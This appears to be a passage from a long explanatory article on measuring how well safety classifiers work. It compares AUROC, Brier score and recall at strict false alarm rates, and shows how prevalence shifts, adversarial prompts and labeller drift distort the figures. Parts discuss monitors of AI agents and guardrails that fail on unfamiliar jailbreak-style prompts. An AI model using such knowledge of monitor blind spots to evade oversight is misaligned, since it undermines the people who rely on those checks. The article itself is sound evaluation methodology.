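Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, the weights follow a curve that peaks at a threshold probability of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The H-measure is 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's average loss to that of a classifier with useless scores, so it runs from 0 to 1. Using data on bank customers, Hand compared a model based on facts such as age and number of children with one based on home value and debts. The second had the higher AUROC (0.591 versus 0.567) but the lower H-measure (0.035 versus 0.038). Both models were poor and the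 differences were tiny, so the example shows only that the two measures can disagree.

The H measure's default weights are a bad fit for severe harms. Cost ratios above 99 get 0.03% of the total weight, and ratios below 1 get half. Hand calls the choice arbitrary and tells researchers who know more about their costs to use other weights. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) later revised the default.

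### Defenses of AUROC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's mathematics but reject his assumption that users always set the best threshold for their costs. They point out that the best threshold on test data may not be the best one later, and that many users don't look for it. They assume instead that the user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. The expected loss, averaged evenly over all cost ratios, then falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the weights on those ratios are the same for every classifier.

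This answers the objection that AUROC is incoherent, but the thresholds it relies on are so bad that, with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, a perfect classifier would still have half the expected loss of a random one. A company that has any idea of its costs wouldn't choose thresholds this way.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, extend the argument to other ways of setting a threshold. They compare two models on one dataset. A naive Bayes model (a simple probability model) ranks cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67 for a decision tree. The tree has the better Brier score, a measure of how close the scores are to the outcomes, at 0.24 against 0.33. The model with the lower expected loss depends on how the user sets the threshold:

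| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Treats scores as probabilities and applies the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Flags a share of cases that depends on the cost ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes is worse when users trust its scores and better when they use only its ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AUROC corresponds to the ranking-only method, in which the share flagged equals the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. That method makes little sense for rare harms. If a miss were 10 times as costly as a false alarm, a company would flag 91% of its traffic, even if only one conversation in a thousand were harmful.

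AUROC is easier to defend when reviewers can read only a fixed number of cases. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, concede that it is coherent in this situation, because whether a case gets flagged depends on how it ranks against the others. But it is useful only if nobody knows yet what that number will be, and it assumes reviewers are equally likely to read any share of the cases, from none to all. If a company's reviewers can read only 0.5% of its conversations, an average that includes performance at 50% doesn't help it.

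AUROC is a coherent measure of ranking. A researcher can reasonably use it to test whether a new training method separates harmful from benign text better, as long as nobody uses the result to choose a classifier for a product.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores and colleagues, who published their critique at the machine learning conference AISTATS in May 2026, sort common measures by whether the user decides each case separately or has to flag a fixed number. They also sort them by whether the user already knows the threshold, or that number, when choosing a classifier.

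| | Decides each case separately | Flags a fixed number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't know the threshold or number yet** | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, precision-recall area |
| **Knows the threshold or number** | Net benefit, or accuracy if r is 1 | Precision or recall among the top-scoring cases |

A classifier that refuses requests automatically belongs in the left column, and one that fills a queue for a fixed team of reviewers belongs in the right. Flores and colleagues think most real decisions belong in the top left. But in their survey of 2,610 papers, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, read the papers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large for a few misread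 papers to explain.

### The Brier score as an average over costs

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a benign one. Lower is better. It equals the average loss over all cost ratios for a company that treats the classifier's scores as probabilities, even though costs don't appear in the formula.

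To see why, let the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 2, as on the Brier curve in the previous section. At a threshold probability t, a false alarm costs 2t and a miss costs 2(1 − t). A benign case with a score of 0.3 is a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.3, and integrating 2t from 0 to 0.3 gives 0.09, or 0.3 squared. A harmful case with the same score is a miss at every threshold above 0.3, and integrating 2(1 − t) from 0.3 to 1 gives 0.49, or 0.7 squared.

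The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold probability, so half the weight goes to cost ratios below 1 and only 1% to ratios above 99. Log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual outcome), spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. Ratios from 10 to 100 therefore count as much as ratios from 1 to 10, which suits severe harms better. But a single harmful case with a score of 0 makes the log loss infinite.

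Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives an example of the effect of the equal weighting. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, while a forecast of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. A company with a cost ratio of 20 has a threshold of 4.8%, so it should act on a 10% chance. It would act if given the 25% forecast but not if given the 0% forecast, even though the 0% forecast has the better Brier score. Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores from different populations, since even perfect predictions score differently when the underlying risks differ. In the running example, a useless classifier that always gave a score of 0 would have a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent.

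### The dispute over clinical use

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) uses cases like this to argue that doctors shouldn't choose tests by Brier score. In its main example, a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. One test has 95% recall and a 50% false alarm rate, and the other has 50% recall and a 5% false alarm rate.

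| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Doctors should prefer the sensitive test, which has the higher net benefit at low thresholds, but the specific test has a much better (lower) Brier score. Its score is still better, by a smaller margin (0.117 versus 0.139), when each test result is replaced by the actual frequency of cancer among patients with that result. Assuming that nobody has cancer gives a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.80 for assuming that everyone has it.

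The last row of the table explains the result. The two tests are equally good at a threshold of 20%, and the specific one is better at higher thresholds. The Brier score gives 80% of its weight to thresholds above 20%, although no doctor would use them for this decision.

Flores and colleagues accept this criticism and change the range. Their restricted Brier score averages the loss only over thresholds between a lower limit, a, and an upper limit, b. The calculation is short:

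1. Raise every score below a to a, and lower every score above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score.
3. Do the same with the outcomes in place of the scores, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b.
4. Subtract the second result from the first and divide by b − a.

Moving the scores loses no relevant information, because scores of 0.9 and 0.3 lead to the same decision at every threshold up to 20%. With a range of 5% to 20%, the restricted score is 0.118 for the sensitive lymph node test and 0.185 for the specific one, so it now favors the right test. Flores and colleagues reran the 2017 comparisons and found that the restricted score ranked the options in much the same order as net benefit did at a 5% threshold.

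Flores and colleagues also show on real data that restricting the Brier score to a range of thresholds can change how models rank. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposals from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, including one they had trained for a 2% threshold. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score when restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662.

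This settles most of the dispute. Both sides now agree that only plausible thresholds should count, and the squared error wasn't the problem. Assel and colleagues never rejected the Brier score altogether. They used it in the early stages of building models and said they hadn't tested versions of it with unequal costs.

Someone still has to choose the range, which takes the same judgment as a decision curve does. The restricted score also doesn't show whether two classifiers' curves cross within the range. A company that knows only that r is between 5 and 50 could use the restricted score to choose between the narrow and wide settings, but the answer would depend on how the company weighted the ratios in that range. Flores and colleagues weight threshold probabilities evenly, so ratios from 5 to 10 get more than half of the weight and ratios from 25 to 50 get about 13%.

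Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues make a similar recommendation in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, an editorial from June 2026. They call choosing a model by its overall AUROC misleading, and say researchers should use either average net benefit or a local AUROC over the thresholds that matter to doctors. The local AUROC is the weaker option because its weights within the range still come from the classifier's own scores.

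### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

A simpler approach is to pick one strict false alarm rate, usually 1% or 0.1%, set each classifier's threshold to meet it, and compare recall. Researchers now commonly do this for monitors, which check what AI agents do, and for probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. This method doesn't require calibrated scores or an estimate of prevalence, and it excludes the parts of the ROC curve that nobody would use.

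*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points to a precedent in privacy research. An attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data can have good average accuracy and still fail to identify any records at a realistic threshold.

At the running example's prevalence, even a classifier with 100% recall would have a precision of only 9% at a 1% false alarm rate, which is the rate of the wide setting. At 0.1%, it would raise 999 false alarms per million conversations and have a precision of 50%. Like any ceiling on false alarms, the chosen rate implies a cost ratio, so a benchmark that reports recall only at 1% may be of little use to a company that needs 0.05%.

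### Reasoning and strict false alarm rates

Chegini and colleagues, most of them at Apple, used this measure to test whether a classifier does better when it reasons in writing before answering. They ran the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks, safety classification and detecting answers that a source text doesn't support. The models included general-purpose ones, models built for reasoning, and a version of Llama 3 8B that they trained on safety examples with written reasoning. Their score was the probability that the model gave to "Unsafe" as its final answer.

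Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by as much as 11.1% among the models trained for these tasks. With reasoning, the safety-trained Llama had 80.6% accuracy, 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false alarm rate across nine test sets at the default threshold of 0.5. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold to cut the false alarm rate to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the same model had 40.0% recall at that false alarm rate.

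| Average recall on safety tests at a 1% false alarm rate | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B, score from word probabilities | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B, confidence stated in words | 15.5% | 10.0% |

The cause seems to be overconfidence. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each word and asked the model for its answer. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Across the false alarms, the average probability rose steadily. Reasoning therefore gave many false alarms some of the highest scores, where no threshold could separate them from real harms. Without reasoning, more of the scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model was less confident in its mistakes.

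The ROC curves for Lynx 8B, a model trained to detect unsupported answers, cross as in the example above. Reasoning raises its AUROC but lowers its recall at false alarm rates under 1%. A team that chose by accuracy or AUROC would turn reasoning on, and would then miss more unsupported answers if it could tolerate only a few false alarms.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using word probabilities. Recall at a 1% false alarm rate was zero on several test sets, probably because the model used only a few different numbers. If 3% of benign cases get a stated confidence of 95, any threshold flags either all of them or none.

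The effect did not hold on questions about COVID-19 research, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, because it made few false alarms there to begin with. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. On the other test sets for unsupported answers, the average was about as good as the better mode, but averaging requires running the model twice. Chegini and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025 with fixed prompts, so a company with a newer model should repeat the comparison at its own false alarm rate.

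### How many benign cases a test needs

A strict false alarm rate is hard to measure on a small test set. Suppose a company tests a classifier on 1,000 benign conversations and it flags one. The measured rate is 0.1%. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the true rate at which one false alarm or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)^1000 + 1000 × p × (1 − p)^999 = 0.025

This gives p = 0.56%. The lower end is 0.0025%, the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of one or more false alarms. In the running example, the company could therefore expect between 25 and about 5,550 false alarms per million conversations. If recall is 60%, precision could be anywhere from 10% to 96%.

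| Benign test cases | False alarms | 95% interval for the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Many public test sets are smaller than the size in the first row. XSTest, one of the three in the Artificial Analysis comparison, has 250 safe prompts, so a 1% false alarm rate allows two false alarms and a 0.1% rate allows none. The threshold then depends on the scores of one or two prompts, and the measured recall changes with it.

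Benign conversations are plentiful, but they need careful labeling. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, a false alarm rate of 0.1% allows ten false alarms. At the running example's prevalence, about ten conversations in that sample would be harmful. If reviewers skipped the labeling and treated the whole sample as benign, most of the ten false alarms counted against a good classifier would be correct detections, and its recall would look much worse than it is.

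## When harmful cases are rare or their share changes

A classifier's precision depends on the prevalence of harmful cases where a company uses it, as well as on how good the classifier is. The table shows the running example's two settings at three prevalences. Each setting's recall and false alarm rate stay the same throughout.

| Prevalence | Precision, narrow setting | Precision, wide setting | Break-even cost ratio |
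|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 49% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 55% | 9% | 27 |
| 0.01% | 11% | 1% | 271 |

The wide setting is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a benign one, and the narrow setting is 1,200 times as likely. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the odds that a flag is correct also fall by a factor of ten. Half of the wide setting's flags are correct when one conversation in 96 is harmful, and half of the narrow setting's are correct when one in 1,201 is.

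The last column matters more for choosing a setting. If r is 100, the company should use the wide setting at the first two prevalences and the narrow one at the third. If it adds the classifier to a homework app for schools, where harm is ten times rarer than in its main product, it should change the setting even if its view of the costs stays the same.

### Spies and suicides

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee's review of the science behind lie detector tests. The US Department of Energy was giving these tests to staff with access to nuclear secrets. The committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using a polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90. It thought real screening would be less accurate.

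| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |

The committee considered this an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal people and missing too many spies. Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches six more spies and wrongly fails 1,559 more employees, or about 260 for each additional spy. Someone could still prefer the sensitive threshold because they consider a missed nuclear spy worse than 260 needless investigations. Two spies pass even at that threshold, however, and their employer may then trust them more than before.

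Suicide is similarly rare, and many hospitals already hold detailed records that could help predict it. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies. Most had good overall accuracy, but for most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

Later models haven't solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records. Average recall ranged from 45% to 82% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 9%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. At the prevalences found in ordinary patient groups, precision was 6% to 17%. Spittal and colleagues also calculated the precision a model would have in other populations if it were ten times as likely to flag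 people who went on to harm themselves as those who didn't. They report the first, fourth and last precision figures below, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Outcome within a year | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
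| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Published studies often make precision look much higher than it would be where cases are rare. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review of 104 studies of suicidal thoughts and behavior, found an average precision of 41% in the 46 that reported it, ranging from 2% to 100%. This is partly because many researchers compare cases with a similar number of healthy controls. Two of the studies that Spittal and colleagues collected show the effect. In one, 47% of 600 children in American emergency departments had harmed themselves, and the model's precision was 90%. In the other, 0.7% of about 530,000 mental health outpatients harmed themselves within 90 days, and the model's precision was 4%. Both models had a false alarm rate of about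 8%. If the children's model kept its recall and false alarm rate among the outpatients, its precision there would be about 7%.

Some of the low precision comes from the threshold. The outpatient model flagged about 8% of patients, so its precision could not have been above about 8% even if it had ranked all of them perfectly. A stricter threshold can raise precision. A model for American Gulf War veterans had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and 60% of its flags were correct at a prevalence of 2.7%, but it caught only 27% of the veterans who harmed themselves.

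Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, agree that existing tools have little clinical value, but object to judging them by precision. They argue for using net benefit instead, which depends on what doctors do for the people flagged and how well it works, though they note that good evidence about this is missing. Their objection is sound, because a precision of 1% is too low to justify keeping someone in the hospital against their will but could be high enough for a friendly phone call, if the call helps.

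### If only the prevalence changes

Sometimes the harmful and benign cases each look the same as before, and only their proportions change. A company can then correct its classifier's scores without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula. If p is the old score, π the old prevalence and π′ the new one, the corrected score is:

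p′ = (p × π′/π) / (p × π′/π + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π))

The formula multiplies the odds of harm by the change in the prevalence odds. It requires scores that were calibrated at the old prevalence.

Suppose the classifier scores a conversation in the homework app at 2%. The scores are calibrated to the main product, where 0.1% of conversations are harmful, but in the app only 0.01% are. The top of the fraction is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, and the bottom is 0.002 + 0.98 × 1.0009, or about 0.983, so the corrected score is about 0.2%. With r at 100, the threshold is 0.99%, so the company should flag a conversation with this score in the main product but not in the app. It could get the same decisions by leaving the scores uncorrected and raising the app's threshold to 9.1%.

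The formula needs the new prevalence, which nobody may have measured. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabeled cases:

1. Start with the old prevalence as a guess.
2. Correct every score using the current guess.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

A rougher method uses only the share of traffic that the classifier flags:

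prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

The wide setting flags 1.094% of the company's traffic, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. But most of those flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false alarm rate greatly distorts the estimate. If the company believes the false alarm rate is 1.05% when it is really 1%, it will estimate a prevalence of 0.05%, half the true figure. The same relative error at the narrow setting would give 0.096%, close to the true figure. A narrow setting is therefore better for tracking a rare harm, even if the company uses a wide one to catch it.

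A few hundred labels can show whether the correction is appropriate. If only prevalence has changed, the odds of harm change by the same factor at every score. Suppose reviewers find that the odds have fallen by a factor of ten among conversations scored around 0.9 but haven't changed among those scored around 0.3. Then the conversations themselves have changed, and no formula based on prevalence can correct the scores.

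### If the mix of cases changes too

Textbooks usually treat recall and the false alarm rate as fixed properties of a test. Monaghan and colleagues advise treating them as stable "for all intents and purposes", but note that prevalence can indirectly affect them. Diagnostic researchers call this indirect effect the spectrum effect. A test makes most of its mistakes on people near the line between sick and healthy, so its error rates depend on how many people are near it.

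*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with a pregnancy test. The test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because most women at the clinic are clearly pregnant and most of their companions are not. The community includes more women in the first days of pregnancy, when it is harder to detect.

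They also simulated a condition such as diabetes, which doctors define by a cutoff on a continuous measure. When the whole population becomes healthier, those who still have the disease are mostly just over the cutoff, so recall falls. Healthy people are further below the cutoff, so the false alarm rate falls too. In these simulations recall and the false alarm rate varied by as much as 30 percentage points.

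The error rates of real tests can also vary with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang and colleagues, 2013), which examined 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In one of every three, recall or the false alarm rate was significantly associated with prevalence. The false alarm rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point of prevalence. Those increases can't be applied directly to a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1%, since a large drop in prevalence would take the calculated rate below zero. But they suggest that a classifier tested on data where half the cases are harmful may have different error rates in ordinary traffic.

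Correcting precision for prevalence therefore solves only part of the problem. In another example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor considers a test for bacterial infection, which affects about 10% of his patients with coughs and colds. One study compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopedic clinic, and found a recall of 97% and a false alarm rate of 3%, which give a precision of 78% at a prevalence of 10%. Another study tested people in the general population and found a recall of 72% and a false alarm rate of 8%, which give a precision of 50% at the same prevalence. If the doctor relied on the first study, he would be wrong about many more patients than he expected, even though he had used the right prevalence.

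Precision can also turn out higher than the old rates would suggest. Suppose that in the homework app the wide setting's recall falls to 80%, because students who ask about something harmful tend to be vague, and its false alarm rate falls to 0.5%, because homework is mostly innocuous. Precision would be 1.6%, compared with 0.9% under the old rates. The company would be pleased with the precision and might not notice that the share of harm it missed had quadrupled to 20%.

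One safeguard can change the mix of cases that reaches the next. In a test described in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave its image generator 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the images broke the rules, and OpenAI's classifiers caught 96.1% of those. OpenAI also ran the prompts, some of them repeatedly, in a "thinking" mode, where the generator often turns a harmful request into a safe one. In that mode, 6.7% of the images broke the rules, but the classifiers caught 87.5% of the violating ones.

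OpenAI doesn't explain the drop in recall. A likely reason is that the thinking mode had already removed the most obvious cases, which left subtler ones for the classifiers. The share of all images that broke the rules and got through was almost the same in both modes, at 0.87% and 0.84%. Comparing only recall would make the thinking mode look much less safe.

### Unfamiliar prompts

The mix of cases also changes when people look for ways around a classifier. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open safety classifiers on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that developers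 had trained some of the classifiers on the public prompts or on very similar ones.

Part of the accuracy gap arises because the two sets have different shares of benign prompts. By Young's counts, about 38% of the public prompts were benign, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. A classifier that caught 20% of harmful prompts in both sets and never raised a false alarm would still drop from 51% accuracy on the public prompts to 26% on the new ones.

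That can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard. Even if it classified every benign public prompt correctly, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones, but it caught at most 36% of the new harmful prompts. Its recall therefore fell by at least about 49 percentage points. Since the new set was small and one researcher designed it to be hard, the exact size of the drop is a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. The new set also had only ten benign prompts, too few to estimate how often the classifiers would raise false alarms on unfamiliar but innocent requests.

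A company should treat recall on a public benchmark as an upper estimate, especially for harms that people actively try to hide. Recalculating precision for the real prevalence won't help if the recall figure is wrong, so the company has to measure recall on its own traffic.

### Measuring recall in live traffic

Precision is easy to measure once a classifier is deployed, because reviewers can read a sample of the flagged conversations and count how many are harmful. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the harmful conversations that the classifier didn't flag, which nobody normally reads.

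The simplest method is to label a random sample of all traffic. To estimate a recall of 60% to within 10 percentage points, the company needs about 92 harmful conversations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 92,000 conversations to find that many. To estimate it to within five points, they would have to read about 370,000.

Sampling by score is much cheaper. The company divides its traffic into bands, reads a larger share of the bands where harm is more common, and gives each harmful conversation a weight equal to the number of conversations it represents. If reviewers read one conversation in five from a band, each harmful one they find there counts as five. The estimate of recall is then:

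recall = weighted harmful conversations flagged / all weighted harmful conversations

Here is how the company might measure the narrow setting's recall on a million conversations, with about 11,100 labels.

| Band | Conversations | Harmful | Labeled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the narrow setting | 1,100 | 600 | 1,100 | 1 |
| Flagged only at the wide setting | 9,840 | 350 | 2,000 | 4.9 |
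| Flagged at neither | 989,060 | 50 | 8,000 | 124 |

The reviewers don't know the numbers in the "harmful" column. They would find all 600 harmful conversations in the first band and about 71 in the second, which count as 350 in the estimate. The standard error of the estimated number of missed harms is about 86. To get the same standard error from a simple random sample of the unflagged conversations, they would have to read about 50,000.

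The last band remains a problem because only 50 of its 989,060 conversations are harmful. A sample of 8,000 will probably contain none of them, and the company would then estimate recall at 600/950, or 63%. If the sample contains one, it stands for about 124 in the band, and the estimate falls to 56%. With two, it falls to 50%. By the usual rule of thumb, if a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Here, that would mean about 370 missed harms in the band and a recall as low as 45%.

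The last band is unrewarding to read, but it contains the harms that the classifier is worst at recognizing, including any new kind that appeared after its training. If a new jailbreak put another 1,000 harmful conversations in that band, a company that sampled only the higher-scoring bands would still estimate recall at 63%, although true recall would be 30%.

Reviewers' mistakes can greatly distort the recall estimate. If reviewers wrongly call one benign conversation in a thousand harmful, they would make about eight such mistakes in a sample of 8,000 from the last band, and each would count as 124 missed harms. The company would then estimate recall at about 31%, half of what it should be. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful case found in that band, which takes little work because there are only a few.

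Companies can also estimate recall from harms they discover some other way. If users report 100 harmful conversations and the classifier had already flagged 60 of them, that suggests a recall of 60%. This works only if the reported conversations are as easy to detect as the rest. People are likely to report blatant cases, which the classifier is also likely to catch, so the estimate will usually be too high. The method is weakest for misuse of a chatbot, since someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

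If the company only wants to know which of two classifiers has the higher recall, it can run both on the same traffic and have reviewers read only the conversations that at least one of them flags. If the first flags 95 harmful conversations and the second flags 60, the first has 95/60, or about 1.6, times the recall of the second, regardless of how many both missed.

### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

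OpenAI's November 2026 launch of a free classifier involves most of these problems. The classifier helps approved organizations find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI (2026) reported an offline and an online evaluation in the accompanying model card, a document describing how the company built and tested the classifier.

An offline evaluation uses images that people have already labeled. OpenAI was able to run one through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says the partnership gave the company access to restricted data from past cases. An online evaluation uses what people upload. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software and was a partner in the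 launch, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the model card explains why precision on the labeled set can look very different from precision on real traffic.

Prevalence alone could produce a large difference, as it does for the wide setting, which has 99% precision on a balanced test set but 9% on the company's traffic. The choice of benign images also matters. A labeled set full of legal pornography and family beach photos would produce a higher false alarm rate than ordinary uploads do, so the offline test could also make the classifier look worse than it is.

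An organization may also remove known images before running the classifier. ROOST describes the usual first step, hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of already identified abuse material. The classifier is meant for the remaining uploads, where abuse is rarer and all of it is new, so recall measured on images from old cases may not apply to them.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing one on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images, find about the same number of abusive ones, and have about twice the precision (the share of flags that are correct). These estimates are consistent, because getting the same number of correct flags from 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1.9. If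 the old classifier raised 1,000 flags and 100 were correct, the new one would raise 520 with 100 correct, and false alarms would fall from 900 to 420.

The choice between these two classifiers is unusually easy because the new one catches as much abuse and raises fewer false alarms, which makes it better at any cost ratio. Nobody has to decide how many innocent users' photos a reviewer should look at to find one abused child. OpenAI would have needed a cost ratio if the new classifier had found noticeably fewer abusive images. It would also need one to decide whether to catch more abuse by lowering the threshold until the new classifier raised as many flags as the old one.

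The comparison doesn't measure how much abuse both classifiers miss. Because they found "about the same number," their recall is about the same, but it could be 50% or 95%. The offline evaluation does measure recall, but only on OpenAI's labeled set, where it varied with the kind of image. ROOST reports that performance was weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI hadn't tested the classifier on video. Recall also differed between racial groups. A platform with a different mix of images should therefore expect a different recall.

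The early partners' results show how much such numbers depend on the setting. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes videos from text, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

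The last figure is a recall and the first is a precision at a strict threshold. A ban also isn't the same as a confirmed image, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone. But even if fal and invideo AI had used the same threshold and the same definition, both results could be correct. Odds of 72 to 28 are about eight times odds of 25 to 75, so the same classifier would produce both numbers if the odds that an image was abusive were about eight times higher at fal. An organization adopting the classifier can't assume it will get either result, and should review the first few hundred flags before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

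Official statistics won't reliably show the prevalence of harmful cases. ROOST warns that reports to NCMEC and other hotlines may rise because more organizations have better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

### Human judges shift too

All these measurements rely on people to label cases correctly, but their judgments depend on how common the target is. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

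Some of these errors may have come from people pressing "no" out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect almost disappeared. But the effect also occurs among experts doing real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer, they missed 12%.

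People can also respond to rarity by widening their idea of what they are looking for. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. At first half the dots were blue. When the share fell to 6%, the volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to be consistent. The same thing happened with threatening faces, and when unethical research proposals became rarer, volunteers rejected proposals they would have accepted before.

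The first effect makes people miss more targets, while the second makes them see targets that aren't there. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback explains much of the difference. When targets were rare, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became stricter about what counted as a target, and people who got no feedback became looser.

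Reviewers of flagged conversations seldom find out whether they were right, so the second effect may be more common among them. None of these experiments involved content moderators, but judging the research proposals was fairly close to their work, because volunteers had to read a text and decide whether it was acceptable.

If labels drift this way, a company could underestimate its own progress. Suppose new safeguards cut harmful conversations from 1,000 to 100 per million, but reviewers gradually come to label 200 borderline conversations per million as harmful too. The company would measure a fall of 70% instead of 90%. If it then retrained the classifier on the new labels, the classifier would also start flagging borderline conversations, and reviewers might count those flags as correct.

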